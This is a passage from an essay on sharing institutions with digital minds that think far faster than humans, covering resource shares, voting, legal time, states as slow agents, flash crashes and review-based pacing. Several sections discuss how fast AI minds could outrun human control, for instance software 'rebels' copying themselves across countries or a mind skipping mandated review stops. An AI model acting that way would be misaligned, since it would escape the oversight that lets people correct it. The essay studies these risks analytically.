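If welfare does grow with subjective time, fast minds could claim much more than extra time to be heard. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being out of resources than humans do. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism would seem to require sacrificing everyone else to it. Thinking faster is one of nine ways the paper lists for a digital mind to become a super-beneficiary.

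Suppose a city has *H* humans and *F* fast minds, and shares out its income in proportion to the subjective time each group lives through. The fast minds' share is

*F* × *s* / (*F* × *s* + *H*)

With a million humans and a thousand fast minds, this gives:

| Speedup factor | Fast minds' share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

A sensible city would consider how much each resident would gain from more income, not just how much experience each has. A fast mind that already had enough electricity might have little use for more, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it could spend extra money on running even faster, and so fit more experience into each year. Its claim to more income would level off only near the limits of the technology.

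A thousand copies at human speed would live through as much subjective time as one mind at *s* = 1,000. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the original paper confuses individuals who benefit more than a human with groups that outnumber humans. A fast mind is a clear example of an individual who benefits more. The distinction matters to people who think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. They could turn down a request to make a thousand copies, but would find it harder to refuse a mind that already exists and wants a longer life.

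Shulman and Bostrom think the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Many non-utilitarians support a universal basic income. If a government paid it according to how much each recipient would benefit, the same money might buy a day of life for a human or a year for a digital mind that is cheap to run. If it paid everyone equally and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payments would have to shrink until humans could no longer live on them.

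#### One mind, one vote

Democracies don't normally give people more votes because they will live with the results for longer. A twenty-year-old will probably live under a new law for much longer than a ninety-year-old, but each has one vote. Fast minds arguably have more at stake in an election than people do, because they experience far more time during each government's term, but giving them extra votes for that reason would depart from this practice. It would also let anyone who could afford faster hardware buy votes.

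If each mind had one vote, a fast mind couldn't gain votes by speeding up, but it could still gain them by making copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to share its vote with any copy it makes. They argue that we would probably adopt a similar rule for humans if people could duplicate themselves at will, so applying it to machines need not be unfair discrimination. If a mind then spent its money on a thousand copies, they would all share one vote, the same number it would have if it spent the money on running a thousand times faster.

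In the later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman argue more generally that we would have to adapt rights such as free speech and freedom to reproduce for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can do. They add that two beings can matter equally without deserving the same treatment. For example, we might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient has more years to gain. If we counted subjective years, this reasoning would favour fast minds, since a mind at *s* = 1,000 with one year left by the clock has a thousand subjective years to lose.

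*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the propositions are too conservative because they are meant to preserve the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in a world where the declaration's basic categories may no longer apply. For example, two copies of a mind that share a vote may have little else in common after they split and think for a thousand years.

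#### Nearly everything for the machines

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

The compromise depends on that growth. If humans own everything now and keep 0.01% of it, the economy has to become 10,000 times larger before they have as much as they do now. So a fair deal would have to begin with a much larger human share and lower it only as wealth grew. The *Propositions* suggest that humanity should control a larger share, perhaps 10% of all the natural resources and wealth within reach. Either share would also have to last after humans could no longer defend it, and Shulman and Bostrom consider ensuring that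 harder than describing a good division.

Voters may offer machines much less than this. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that within a decade of the first digital mind, there would be moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm but only limited support for giving them full civil rights. Most also doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would make up much of the total by then.

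### Choosing a rule

If shared rules count all time by the clock, humans and fast minds can both check whether a month has passed and agree on the answer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that AI systems should be predictable to the people they affect, and compare them to courts, which follow precedent partly so that people who sign a contract know how it will be carried out. Clock time is fair to people in almost every case, but it could be very unfair to a fast mind in prison.

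Counting everything in subjective time would be better for that prisoner but much worse for people, who would get 43 minutes' notice. It would also be hard to apply. A court could compare an emulation's speed with that of a human brain, but an AGI with a very different design might have no definite *s*. Mogensen compares measuring thought across very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

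A law could instead use whichever count protects the weaker party. This works well for notice periods, since the human tenant keeps the full thirty days. But in the fraud case, the prisoner is weaker than the state and the victims may be weaker than the prisoner, so the rule could support either count. A rule that protects the slower party would be easier to apply, because speed is usually easier to establish than weakness. However, the slower party is not always the one who needs help, as when a fast mind with no money owes a debt to a human-run bank.

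The best option seems to be to choose a count according to what each period of time is for.

| Purpose of the time | What to count | Example for a mind at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting how much someone suffers | The sufferer's subjective time | Ten years in prison lasts 3.7 days |
| Giving someone time to think | That party's subjective time | Ten days to consider an offer lasts 14 minutes |
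| Letting physical work or slow harms run their course | Clock time | A ten-year guarantee on a bridge lasts ten years |
| Letting several parties plan around one date | Clock time | A loan falls due on the same day for everyone |

Many rules have more than one purpose, and a law could count time differently for each. A court could confine an artificial mind that committed fraud for ten subjective years, then bar it from handling other people's money for ten years by the clock. The prisoner would suffer no longer than a human serving ten years, and the public would be just as well protected.

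Notice periods split up in the same way. If a tenant needs *T* days of thinking and *P* days of waiting for other people and machinery, then

fair notice = *T* / *s* + *P*

A person who needs ten days to choose a new home and twenty to arrange the move should get thirty days. A mind at *s* = 1,000 could make a comparable choice in about 14 minutes, so if technicians need twenty days to install its new servers, it should get twenty days and 14 minutes. If it could copy itself to another data centre in an hour, an hour and a quarter would be enough.

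The court might also consider running the fraudster at human speed for ten years, so that the sentence lasted ten years both by the calendar and in the fraudster's experience. But other fast minds would live through 10,000 years in the meantime, and the fraudster would return to a society it no longer knew. Pausing it for ten years would cause the same problem and give it no time to reflect on what it had done.

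Whatever the court decides, it would have to fix the prisoner's speed as well as the length of the sentence. If the sentence were counted in subjective time, a prisoner who got onto hardware a million times faster than a human brain could serve ten years in about five minutes. If it were counted in clock time, a cruel jailer could use the same hardware to make the prisoner live through ten million years.

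Even if we choose how each rule counts time by the rule's purpose, fast minds will still face some long waits, such as the landlord's 82 years. How unfair this is depends on what the landlord does in the meantime. If it stays awake with nothing else to do, giving its tenant a month is a heavy burden. If it pauses, it has no wait to endure under the principle of subjective time, and its only burden is making up lost work.

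## States and companies as large, slow agents

People already deal with parties that answer far more slowly than they do. A builder who sues a customer over an unpaid bill may wait most of a year for a court to decide, and a company that wants a law changed may wait much longer. Yet people, companies and states share many rules and mostly keep them. If a state counts as an agent, humans have shared norms for centuries with agents slower than themselves.

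### What makes an organisation an agent

A group agent is an organisation, such as a state or company, that forms aims and acts on them as a unit. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for this in a 2011 book. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them, an agent has:

- beliefs, or at least internal states that represent how things are
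- goals, or at least internal states that represent how it would like things to be
- a capacity to act in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit treat these conditions as sufficient as well as necessary, so an agent needs neither a brain nor consciousness. An airline meets all three if it forecasts more demand for flights to Spain, wants to make a profit and adds flights. The pedestrians in a street don't meet them, and List also excludes workers on strike, because they act together but remain separate agents.

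List argues that "Microsoft wants higher profits" means more than that its managers want them, because we can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and political scientists model the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. If our best explanations need group agents, he says, we have provisional grounds for thinking they exist, as we do with gravity.

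A group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors agree that their company should buy a factory only if customers will want its product, the price is fair and the site is safe. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Customers will want the product | The price is fair | The site is safe | Buy the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
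| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each reason passes by two votes to one, so the company buys the factory although all three directors think it shouldn't.

In the same way, a group can bear blame that can't be fully assigned to its members. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy procedures throughout the ferry company, but no individual bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List would hold the company itself responsible in such cases, for example by targeting its assets or its permission to operate.

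Group agents can also follow norms in Bicchieri's sense. A company that pays its suppliers on time while its competitors do, but pays late once its competitors start paying late, follows the norm conditionally. So norms already apply to some agents that are not individual humans, and applying them did not require deciding whether companies are conscious.

### Hobbes's artificial man

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, bigger and stronger than the natural kind, whom people make for their own protection. He compared the sovereign to its soul, officials to its joints, reward and punishment to its nerves, advisers to its memory, and civil war to its death.

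Hobbes described the state as an artificial man because people create it by agreement. Each person promises all the others to give up the right of self-government to one ruler or assembly, if the others do the same. The multitude then counts as a single person, which Hobbes called a "mortal god", and the sovereign acts with everyone's authority.

Hobbes's artificial man, the state, can decide as quickly as a natural one if its sovereign is a king, even when the decision is to go to war. Modern states are slower partly because people wanted them to be. Parliaments debate a bill more than once, ministries consult the people a rule will affect, and the loser of a court case can appeal. Some of this delay protects people from hasty uses of power, so a faster state would not always be better.

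### Runciman's handover

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman takes up Hobbes's image and argues that states and corporations are superhuman machines, which people have been building since the seventeenth century. We made them to make our lives safer, healthier and richer. They can do things that no individual can, and what their members think and do doesn't fully explain their power.

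Runciman thinks modern states and companies have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome, because people can copy them. Much the same design has worked in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. He calls the result the First Singularity, in which economic growth took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. If artificial minds transform human life again, they will do so in a world already run by older artificial agents, namely states and companies.

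He raises the objection that states and companies are only extensions of us. He answers that they work in much the same way regardless of who belongs to them, and that the more closely they resemble us, the more carefully we should look for differences, because otherwise we will excuse the choices they make on our behalf.

In Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, Steve Donoghue says the comparison between AI and states or corporations has a central flaw, because states and corporations consist of human beings and can't exist apart from them, whereas AI increasingly can. He also denies that anyone ever created a state or company as a tool, since power shaped states and profit shaped companies. This second objection goes too far, because many towns have set up companies to build a bridge or supply water. But the first is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about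 AGIs from states.

Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean little more than "collective". A trade union or a choir would then be artificial too, which makes the likeness to machines much less striking. Eagleton also objects to the story that "we" handed over control, and calls what happened a "smash-and-grab". The millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism did not hand over anything, and he thinks states mostly served one class.

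Runciman does mention colonial exploitation and global wars among the harms that states and companies have done. Eagleton's criticism still matters because it concerns whether people and states ever really shared norms. Those who impose a rule by force may see it as a common norm even when the people living under it see it as occupation.

### How much slower a state is

People make simple choices in about a second. In *Working memory and attention in choice*, participants took 0.83 seconds on average to pick between two delayed payments. Harder decisions take longer. In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, 398 people faced simulated emergencies, and they typically took about 25 seconds to understand the situation and just under six more to decide. Choosing a job or a home can take days or weeks.

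States take much longer. EU laws that passed at first reading in the 2019–2024 parliament took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). In England and Wales, the Law Gazette reports, the median small claim that went to trial between April and June 2026 took 41 weeks to reach trial, and the median larger claim took 55.9 weeks. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly* gives a shorter time for small claims six months earlier, 36.1 weeks.

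Appeals add years to a court case. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice and the National Recovery and Resilience Plan* puts the estimated length of an Italian civil case that goes through all three levels of court at 1,789 days, down from 2,512 in 2019.

The table compares these times with a 30-second emergency decision and with a week's careful thought.

| State decision | Time | Compared with 30 seconds | Compared with a week |
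|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim, England and Wales | 41 weeks | 830,000 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Larger civil claim, England and Wales | 55.9 weeks | 1.1 million | 56 |
| EU law, first reading | 17 months | 1.5 million | 74 |
| EU law, second reading | 39 months | 3.4 million | 170 |
| Italian civil case, all three levels | 1,789 days | 5.2 million | 256 |

The last column is closer to a fair comparison than the million-fold gap, because nobody drafts a law in 30 seconds. By that measure, people are roughly 40 to 260 times as fast as a state. A mind at *s* = 74 would find us about as slow as we find the EU's lawmakers. At *s* = 1,000, the gap would be well outside the range in which people and states have any experience of keeping common rules.

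A long wait also doesn't mean that the state thinks slowly. Suppose a judge hears and decides a small claim in three hours. The other 99.96% of the 41 weeks would go on paperwork, preparation and other people's cases.

The same courts also issued 368,000 judgments in those three months, or one every 21 seconds, day and night. Most were routine, since 94% were default judgments, which courts usually give when the defendant has not responded. But about 12,000 claims went to trial, or one every 11 minutes. In the terms used for AI agents, a state has high throughput and a long response time, so it is more like a thousand human-speed copies with a long queue than one very slow mind.

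### How people and states keep norms anyway

A driver at a red light knows what to do without consulting the state, because the state set the rule long ago and published it. The state's slowness therefore doesn't delay the driver. Published rules also give people most of the expectations that a norm needs. Drivers know what the state requires, and they know that other drivers know it too.

A fast mind could consult a published rule at its own pace, so this method works at any speed until somebody needs to change the rule. At *s* = 1,000, the 17 months it takes to pass an EU law would last about 1,400 years for the fast mind, roughly the time since King Æthelberht of Kent issued his laws.

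When a situation calls for a new decision, people usually deal with an official rather than the whole state. A police officer at an accident decides within seconds who should move and which road to close. The law that gives the officer this authority may have taken years to pass, but people can talk with the officer at an ordinary pace.

Emergencies can be too big for one officer to handle and too fast for a parliament to debate, so states pass laws in advance that let a minister close a port or call out the army, and they write plans to follow. Sandberg calls such plans "cached" actions, and thinks they could matter if AI advanced too quickly for considered decisions but slowly enough for humans to respond.

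People do the same thing in conversation. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, the usual gap between speakers is about 0.2 seconds, although finding a word and getting ready to say it takes more than 0.6 seconds. Speakers manage this by starting to prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. A slow party can therefore answer in less time than it needs to prepare the answer, provided it has guessed the question.

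Sandberg uses nuclear missiles to show how little time there may be. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is long enough for a telephone call. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, so an accidental launch there would leave almost no time to find out that it was an accident, whatever plans people had made.

Finally, courts correct mistakes after the event. This works for the builder with the unpaid bill because being paid 41 weeks late, with interest, is still worthwhile. For a mind at *s* = 1,000, the same wait would last 786 years, and a full set of Italian appeals would take 4,900 years. A correction that late may help no one, especially if the mind has changed as much as Harris feared.

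Norms also limit how slow a state, as the slower party, may be. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states have accepted a duty to give people a court hearing "within a reasonable time", and people can complain if their own country's courts take too long. The Council of Europe noted in June 2026 that long proceedings remain a problem despite the remedies its members have introduced.

### When the capital answers too late

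All of these methods assume that the slow party can still put things right when it finally acts. Sandberg points out that an empire can't function if a province can rebel and dig in before troops arrive from the capital. The empire holds together only if

time for news to arrive + time to decide + time for troops to arrive < time the province needs to dig in

Suppose news takes 20 days to reach the capital, the emperor needs 10 days to decide, and the army needs 60 days to march, for a total of 90 days. If the rebels need 60 days to plan and another 60 to build walls and train soldiers, the army arrives 30 days before they are ready.

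Now suppose the rebels think a thousand times faster but build their walls no faster than before. The planning takes an hour and a half instead of 60 days, so they are ready a month before the army arrives. Software rebels might not need walls. If they could secure themselves by copying their files to computers in several countries, the physical part might take only hours.

Empires dealt with the problem by giving local governors enough power to respond on their own. Sandberg thinks real societies and organisations tend to contain faster, lower-level parts for the same reason. But a governor with an army is also well placed to rebel, as Julius Caesar did when he marched on Rome while governor of Gaul.

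Sandberg adds that the problem gets worse if thinking speeds up but communication does not. The provinces then have a stronger reason to act alone, because waiting for orders slows them down. A fast mind that has to wait for human approval would be like a province with a very distant capital.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Donoghue makes the most damaging objection, which is that when a person and a state keep a norm, people hold the expectations on both sides. The clerk at the tax office thinks at the same speed as the taxpayer and knows what it is like to wait for a refund. List makes the related point that group agents consist of people, whereas people at most build and operate an AI system, which may then run with little or no human input. So the norms that people and states have long shared may mostly be norms between people.

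A state acts slowly, but it can deal with a citizen at the citizen's own speed because it has human officials. Humanity has no members who could do the same with artificial minds that think a thousand times faster than humans, so it would have to rely on machines for the job.

States and companies are slow, but they are also usually stronger than the people they deal with. A tax office can take six years to catch an evader because it will still exist then and can still call on the police. In the repeated game, this patience and certainty can keep people honest for a long time. When a weak government takes a year to answer letters, people tend to stop writing. If AGIs became stronger than people, we would be slow without the power that makes slowness workable for states.

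Responding faster than a state gives a citizen no great advantage in thought either. An EU law takes 17 months, so a lobbyist who wants to get round it has 17 months to think. If 10,000 officials across Europe worked on such matters for the same period, they would put in about 14,000 years between them. Their combined work would not match the insight of one person who thought for 14,000 years, but the state would still have done more thinking than the lobbyist. A mind at *s* = 1,000,000 would have 1.4 million years to think in those 17 months, an advantage nobody has ever had over a government.

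States and companies are a mixed precedent. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong describes markets, bureaucracies and corporations as "slow-AI" systems. He thinks modern life would collapse without them, but that they can be terrifying for the people caught up in them. His examples include the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust. The officials who ran it were human, thought at human speed and shared a language and much of a culture with many of their victims, but this did not protect those people.

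### Why states serve people at all

States have nevertheless come to do a great deal for their citizens, and the reason may matter more than their speed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people largely because states need them. People visibly control a government by voting, but they also have less visible control because the government needs them to work, pay taxes, fight in the army and staff its offices, and needs most of them to obey most laws without being forced.

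Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the regime. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

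Suppose schools, courts and hospitals cost a government 20 a year, and neglecting them would halve the taxes it collects from workers. While workers pay 60, neglect saves 20 but loses 30, so even a selfish government maintains them. If machines take over most of the work and workers pay only 10, neglect still saves 20 but loses only 5, so a selfish government no longer has a financial reason to maintain them.

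Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken every part of this dependence. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, a large change in a country like the United States, where about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. Machines might draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow. Countries and companies that kept people in these jobs would lose ground to rivals that did not, so this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone.

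The process doesn't require a large speedup factor either, though speed would make it harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think AI workers would act too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. They also expect harmful ideas to spread before people can develop resistance to them. A change that looks gradual may still be quick for a government. If people lost their importance to the state over ten years, the EU could pass about seven laws in sequence, each in response to how the last had worked, or three if all went to a second reading.

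Norway is a reason to doubt the most pessimistic version of the argument. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it remained one after the oil money came in. Good institutions may therefore survive the loss of the conditions that produced them, if they are in place first. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and patrol its borders, because oil can't do that work. The country therefore doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people for anything.

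*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while machines still needed people to build and repair them, we would keep some of our bargaining power. But it would have to stop early enough, because a government could automate its police long before machines could do every other job. That would remove one of the oldest checks on a dictator, the possibility that guards might refuse an order.

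### Which role humans would play

Humans would be slower than fast AGIs, as a state is slower than its citizens, but they might also be the less powerful party, like the citizens. The analogy's implications for shared norms depend on which of these similarities matters.

If people kept control of the law, the electricity and the means of force, AGIs would be like citizens with a very slow government. They could follow its published rules and plan around its delays, as companies do. But people could also harm AGIs, since a law that wronged the machines might take 1,400 of their years to change. If AGIs could suffer, they would be like people whose lives are held up by an impersonal bureaucracy, and humanity would be that bureaucracy.

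Humanity also falls short of being an agent in List's sense, because it has no procedure for forming a single view and acting on it. Unlike Sandberg's empire, which had one capital, humanity is divided into about two hundred states and many companies, which compete with one another. Fast minds that disliked one government's terms could look for better terms elsewhere before the governments had time to meet.

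If AGIs were both faster and stronger, the history of states and citizens would be less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues suggest comparing humans instead to many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and keeping in touch, but they have little influence over the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish beside a machine society while humans had little influence over where that society was going.

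States might also become faster. Sandberg expects faster computing to increase their power, for example by letting a government find anyone in real time instead of having to search its files. Runciman worries that states, companies and AIs may cooperate and leave people out, because they have more in common with each other than with us. People would then face a state that acts as fast as its machines, has no human clerks to hear their complaints, and has little need for their taxes.

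A law could keep people necessary by requiring a human signature on important decisions. But this dependence is weaker than the older kind, such as a king's need for soldiers, which he could not abolish. A legislature could repeal the signature requirement in about 17 months, and a faster legislature could do it overnight.

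## Institutions for fast and slow members

Stock markets already bring people and much faster machines under one set of rules. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of the volume on US stock markets in 2019. High-frequency trading, as Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, uses powerful computers and complex algorithms to trade securities very quickly. Defenders say that it makes markets more efficient and trading easier. Critics think it makes markets unstable and puts investors who can't afford the equipment at a disadvantage.

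An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. When several traders offer the same price, most exchanges serve whoever got there first. This first-come, first-served norm worked well enough when all the traders were human, but among machines, being first can depend on the length of a cable. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, mention a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders five milliseconds.

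### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

SEC and CFTC staff traced the flash crash of May 6, 2010 to a large investor that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though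 few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

Each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do, but the combination caused trouble. Sandberg lists this kind of failure, in which the parts of a system work well but the whole does not, as a distinct way of losing control.

An automatic rule stopped the fall in futures. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that its system paused trading for five seconds to let more buyers and sellers enter the market. The price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 within three minutes. Five seconds gives people very little time to reassess a trade, so machines presumably did most of the reassessing.

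The pause applied only to futures. Many firms had withdrawn from trading individual shares, and some shares sold for a cent. The stock market's circuit breaker required a fall of at least 10% in the whole market, so it never tripped. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades in the following weeks, according to Lincoln Daily News. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the fall, so sales at half price stood.

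### Swings too quick to watch

Johnson and colleagues looked for smaller events of the same kind. They counted a swing if a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8%, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such swings between 2006 and 2011, roughly a dozen per trading day, including one crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern of market price swings changed for crashes lasting less than about 650 milliseconds and sudden rises lasting less than about 950. They concluded that people no longer take part at these speeds, leaving only machines to trade with each other.

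Their explanation is crowding. In their model, *N* traders watch the last *m* price moves and choose from 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> distinct strategies. If fast programs have time to look at only the last three moves, there are 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders average more than 60 to each, so large groups happen to buy or sell at the same moment. With ten moves there are 2,048 strategies, and crowds rarely form. Four times as many traders would make price swings four times as large in the crowded market, but only about twice as large in the uncrowded one.

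An AGI need not be that simple. At *s* = 1,000,000, a millisecond is nearly 17 minutes of thought, enough to consider many strategies. But a thousand copies of one model might still choose the same strategy, however carefully each one thought.

Later work casts doubt on how much the machines' reactions to one another matter. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of the swings they studied, a single order, which a person could place by hand, caused the largest part of the price change. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 swings in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 swings came on one day, nearly all of them in American Airlines.

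Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a thin order book, with too few offers to absorb an order. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before a swing, and the largest jumps tended to come with little trading. Their evidence seems better than the evidence for the crowding model, because it follows what happened around each swing. If they are right, a market with no fast machines could produce many of the same jumps, but people still couldn't step in during a swing.

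People can get used to events too fast to watch. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* notes that many in the market stopped tracking flash events because they happen so often. A society can hardly enforce a norm if it can't work out afterwards who broke it, and records don't always show this. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* recounts that officials studied individual traders' records after the October 2014 flash event in US government bonds and found no clear, single cause.

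### Breakers and batches

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. Within months of the Flash Crash, US exchanges were testing one on individual shares. If a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. About 30 shares in the S&P 500 had fallen that quickly on 6 May. The exchanges later replaced this rule with moving price bands, typically 5% either side of the recent average for the largest companies, and regulators made the bands permanent in 2019. A swing of 0.8% is well within such a band, so most of the events that Johnson and colleagues counted would not trigger it.

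Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose changing the queue itself. Their exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then settle them all together at one price. Within each batch it makes no difference who came first. Suppose one trader reacts to news *d* seconds sooner than another, and the exchange holds an auction every *τ* seconds. The faster trader gains from the lead only if the news arrives in the last moments before an auction, which happens for a share of news equal to

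*d* / *τ*

up to a maximum of 100%. With a lead of one millisecond and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that is 1%. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* concludes that traders would then compete on price instead of speed and could stop spending money on tiny advantages. In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers, and that batches should make small flash crashes less likely.

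Most exchanges have not taken the advice. Some European ones run brief auctions alongside continuous trading, but Taiwan's stock exchange switched in 2020 from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading. The American exchange IEX uses a milder remedy, delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

| Rule | Clock time | At *s* = 1,000 | At *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
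| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | 0.35 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Batch auction | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| CME's pause in 2010 | 5 seconds | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| Halt in a single share | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |

Only the last of these would give a person time to think. The short rules make dealings between fast machines fairer but do little for people. Under the formula, a person one second slower than a machine would need an auction every 100 seconds to get the same protection. If the person needed a week to consider the matter, the interval would have to be nearly two years.

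Democratic elections already count votes in batches, so a vote cast at seven in the morning counts the same as one cast at nine at night. But batching removes the advantage of speed only at the moment of decision. The faster party can still use all the time between elections to think, plan and persuade.

### Two gaps in speed

Sandberg distinguishes two problems that faster computing creates: a cybernetic gap, when a process runs faster than whatever is supposed to control it, and an ethical gap, when it runs faster than people can work out what they want from it.

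A breaker can close the control gap, because it reacts as quickly as the trading programs do. It leaves the deliberation gap open, since people chose the threshold in advance and may have chosen badly. Sandberg points out that a breaker stops only the events its designers described, which can give people a false sense of security. It will also stop trading unnecessarily if the warning sign appears in harmless situations, and miss any dangers that arrive without the sign. For example, a hundred shares that start moving in step could each stay inside its band while the market as a whole became much more fragile.

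Societies of fast and slow minds could borrow four designs from markets and governments. Fast parties could wait at agreed points, people could appoint fast representatives, rules that change slowly could govern rules that change quickly, or the law could require fast parties to keep their work understandable.

### Making fast parties wait

Suppose a fast mind has a project that takes ten years of its own time, in ten equal stages, and people get a week to review the work after each stage.

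| | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Project without reviews | 3.7 days | 5 minutes |
| Project with ten reviews | 74 days | 70 days |
| Length of one review for the fast mind | 19 years | 19,000 years |

With reviews, increasing speed from *s* = 1,000 to *s* = 1,000,000 saves only four days, so pacing would remove much of the reason to buy extra speed. It would also make cheating more tempting, because a mind that skipped the reviews would finish about 20 times sooner at the lower speed and about 19,000 times sooner at the higher one.

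Fast minds might still accept the rule if it covered all of them, since none would then fall behind its rivals. Waiting also gives everyone time to check the facts. Sandberg mentions that oil prices jumped in 2013 when the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had begun 40 years earlier. Trading programs that stop to check a signal trade too late, and once the price has moved, it makes sense to respond to the new price as well as the facts.

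The control gap remains, because a person can't see that a fast mind has skipped a stop until long afterward. A machine would have to enforce the stops. This is easiest when the next stage needs something physical, such as a delivery of chemicals or more electricity, and hardest when it needs only more thought.

Pacing narrows the deliberation gap as long as people have enough reviewers. In the example, each fast mind would go through about 50 reviews a year, enough to occupy one person roughly full time at either speed. A city could supply the thousand reviewers needed for a thousand fast minds, but a billion fast minds would need a billion reviewers. People would then have to save reviews for steps that are hard to reverse, and somebody would have to recognise those steps beforehand.

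### Sending a fast representative

Most ordinary investors leave trading to a fund or a broker, whose programs act for them, rather than compete with high-speed trading programs themselves. People could do the same in politics by having an AI represent them, one that thinks as fast as the other AIs.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, expect that AI systems will act much faster than human regulators can respond. They imagine a company whose AI secures the permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can object. An AI representing those people could negotiate limits on the project while it was still a plan. But Edelman and colleagues think guessing people's wishes from their past preferences would not be enough, because such a representative would not be accountable to anyone and people's views change with circumstances.

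They prefer to give the representative a record of what people value and why. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some began with the Bible's teaching and, on reflection, cared whether the girl could consult a trusted mentor. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

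That is encouraging for a single difficult question. But a representative at *s* = 1,000 that consulted people once a week would have to apply the map to questions nobody had thought of during the interviews, for 19 years of its own time between consultations. At *s* = 1,000,000, it would have to do so for 19,000 years.

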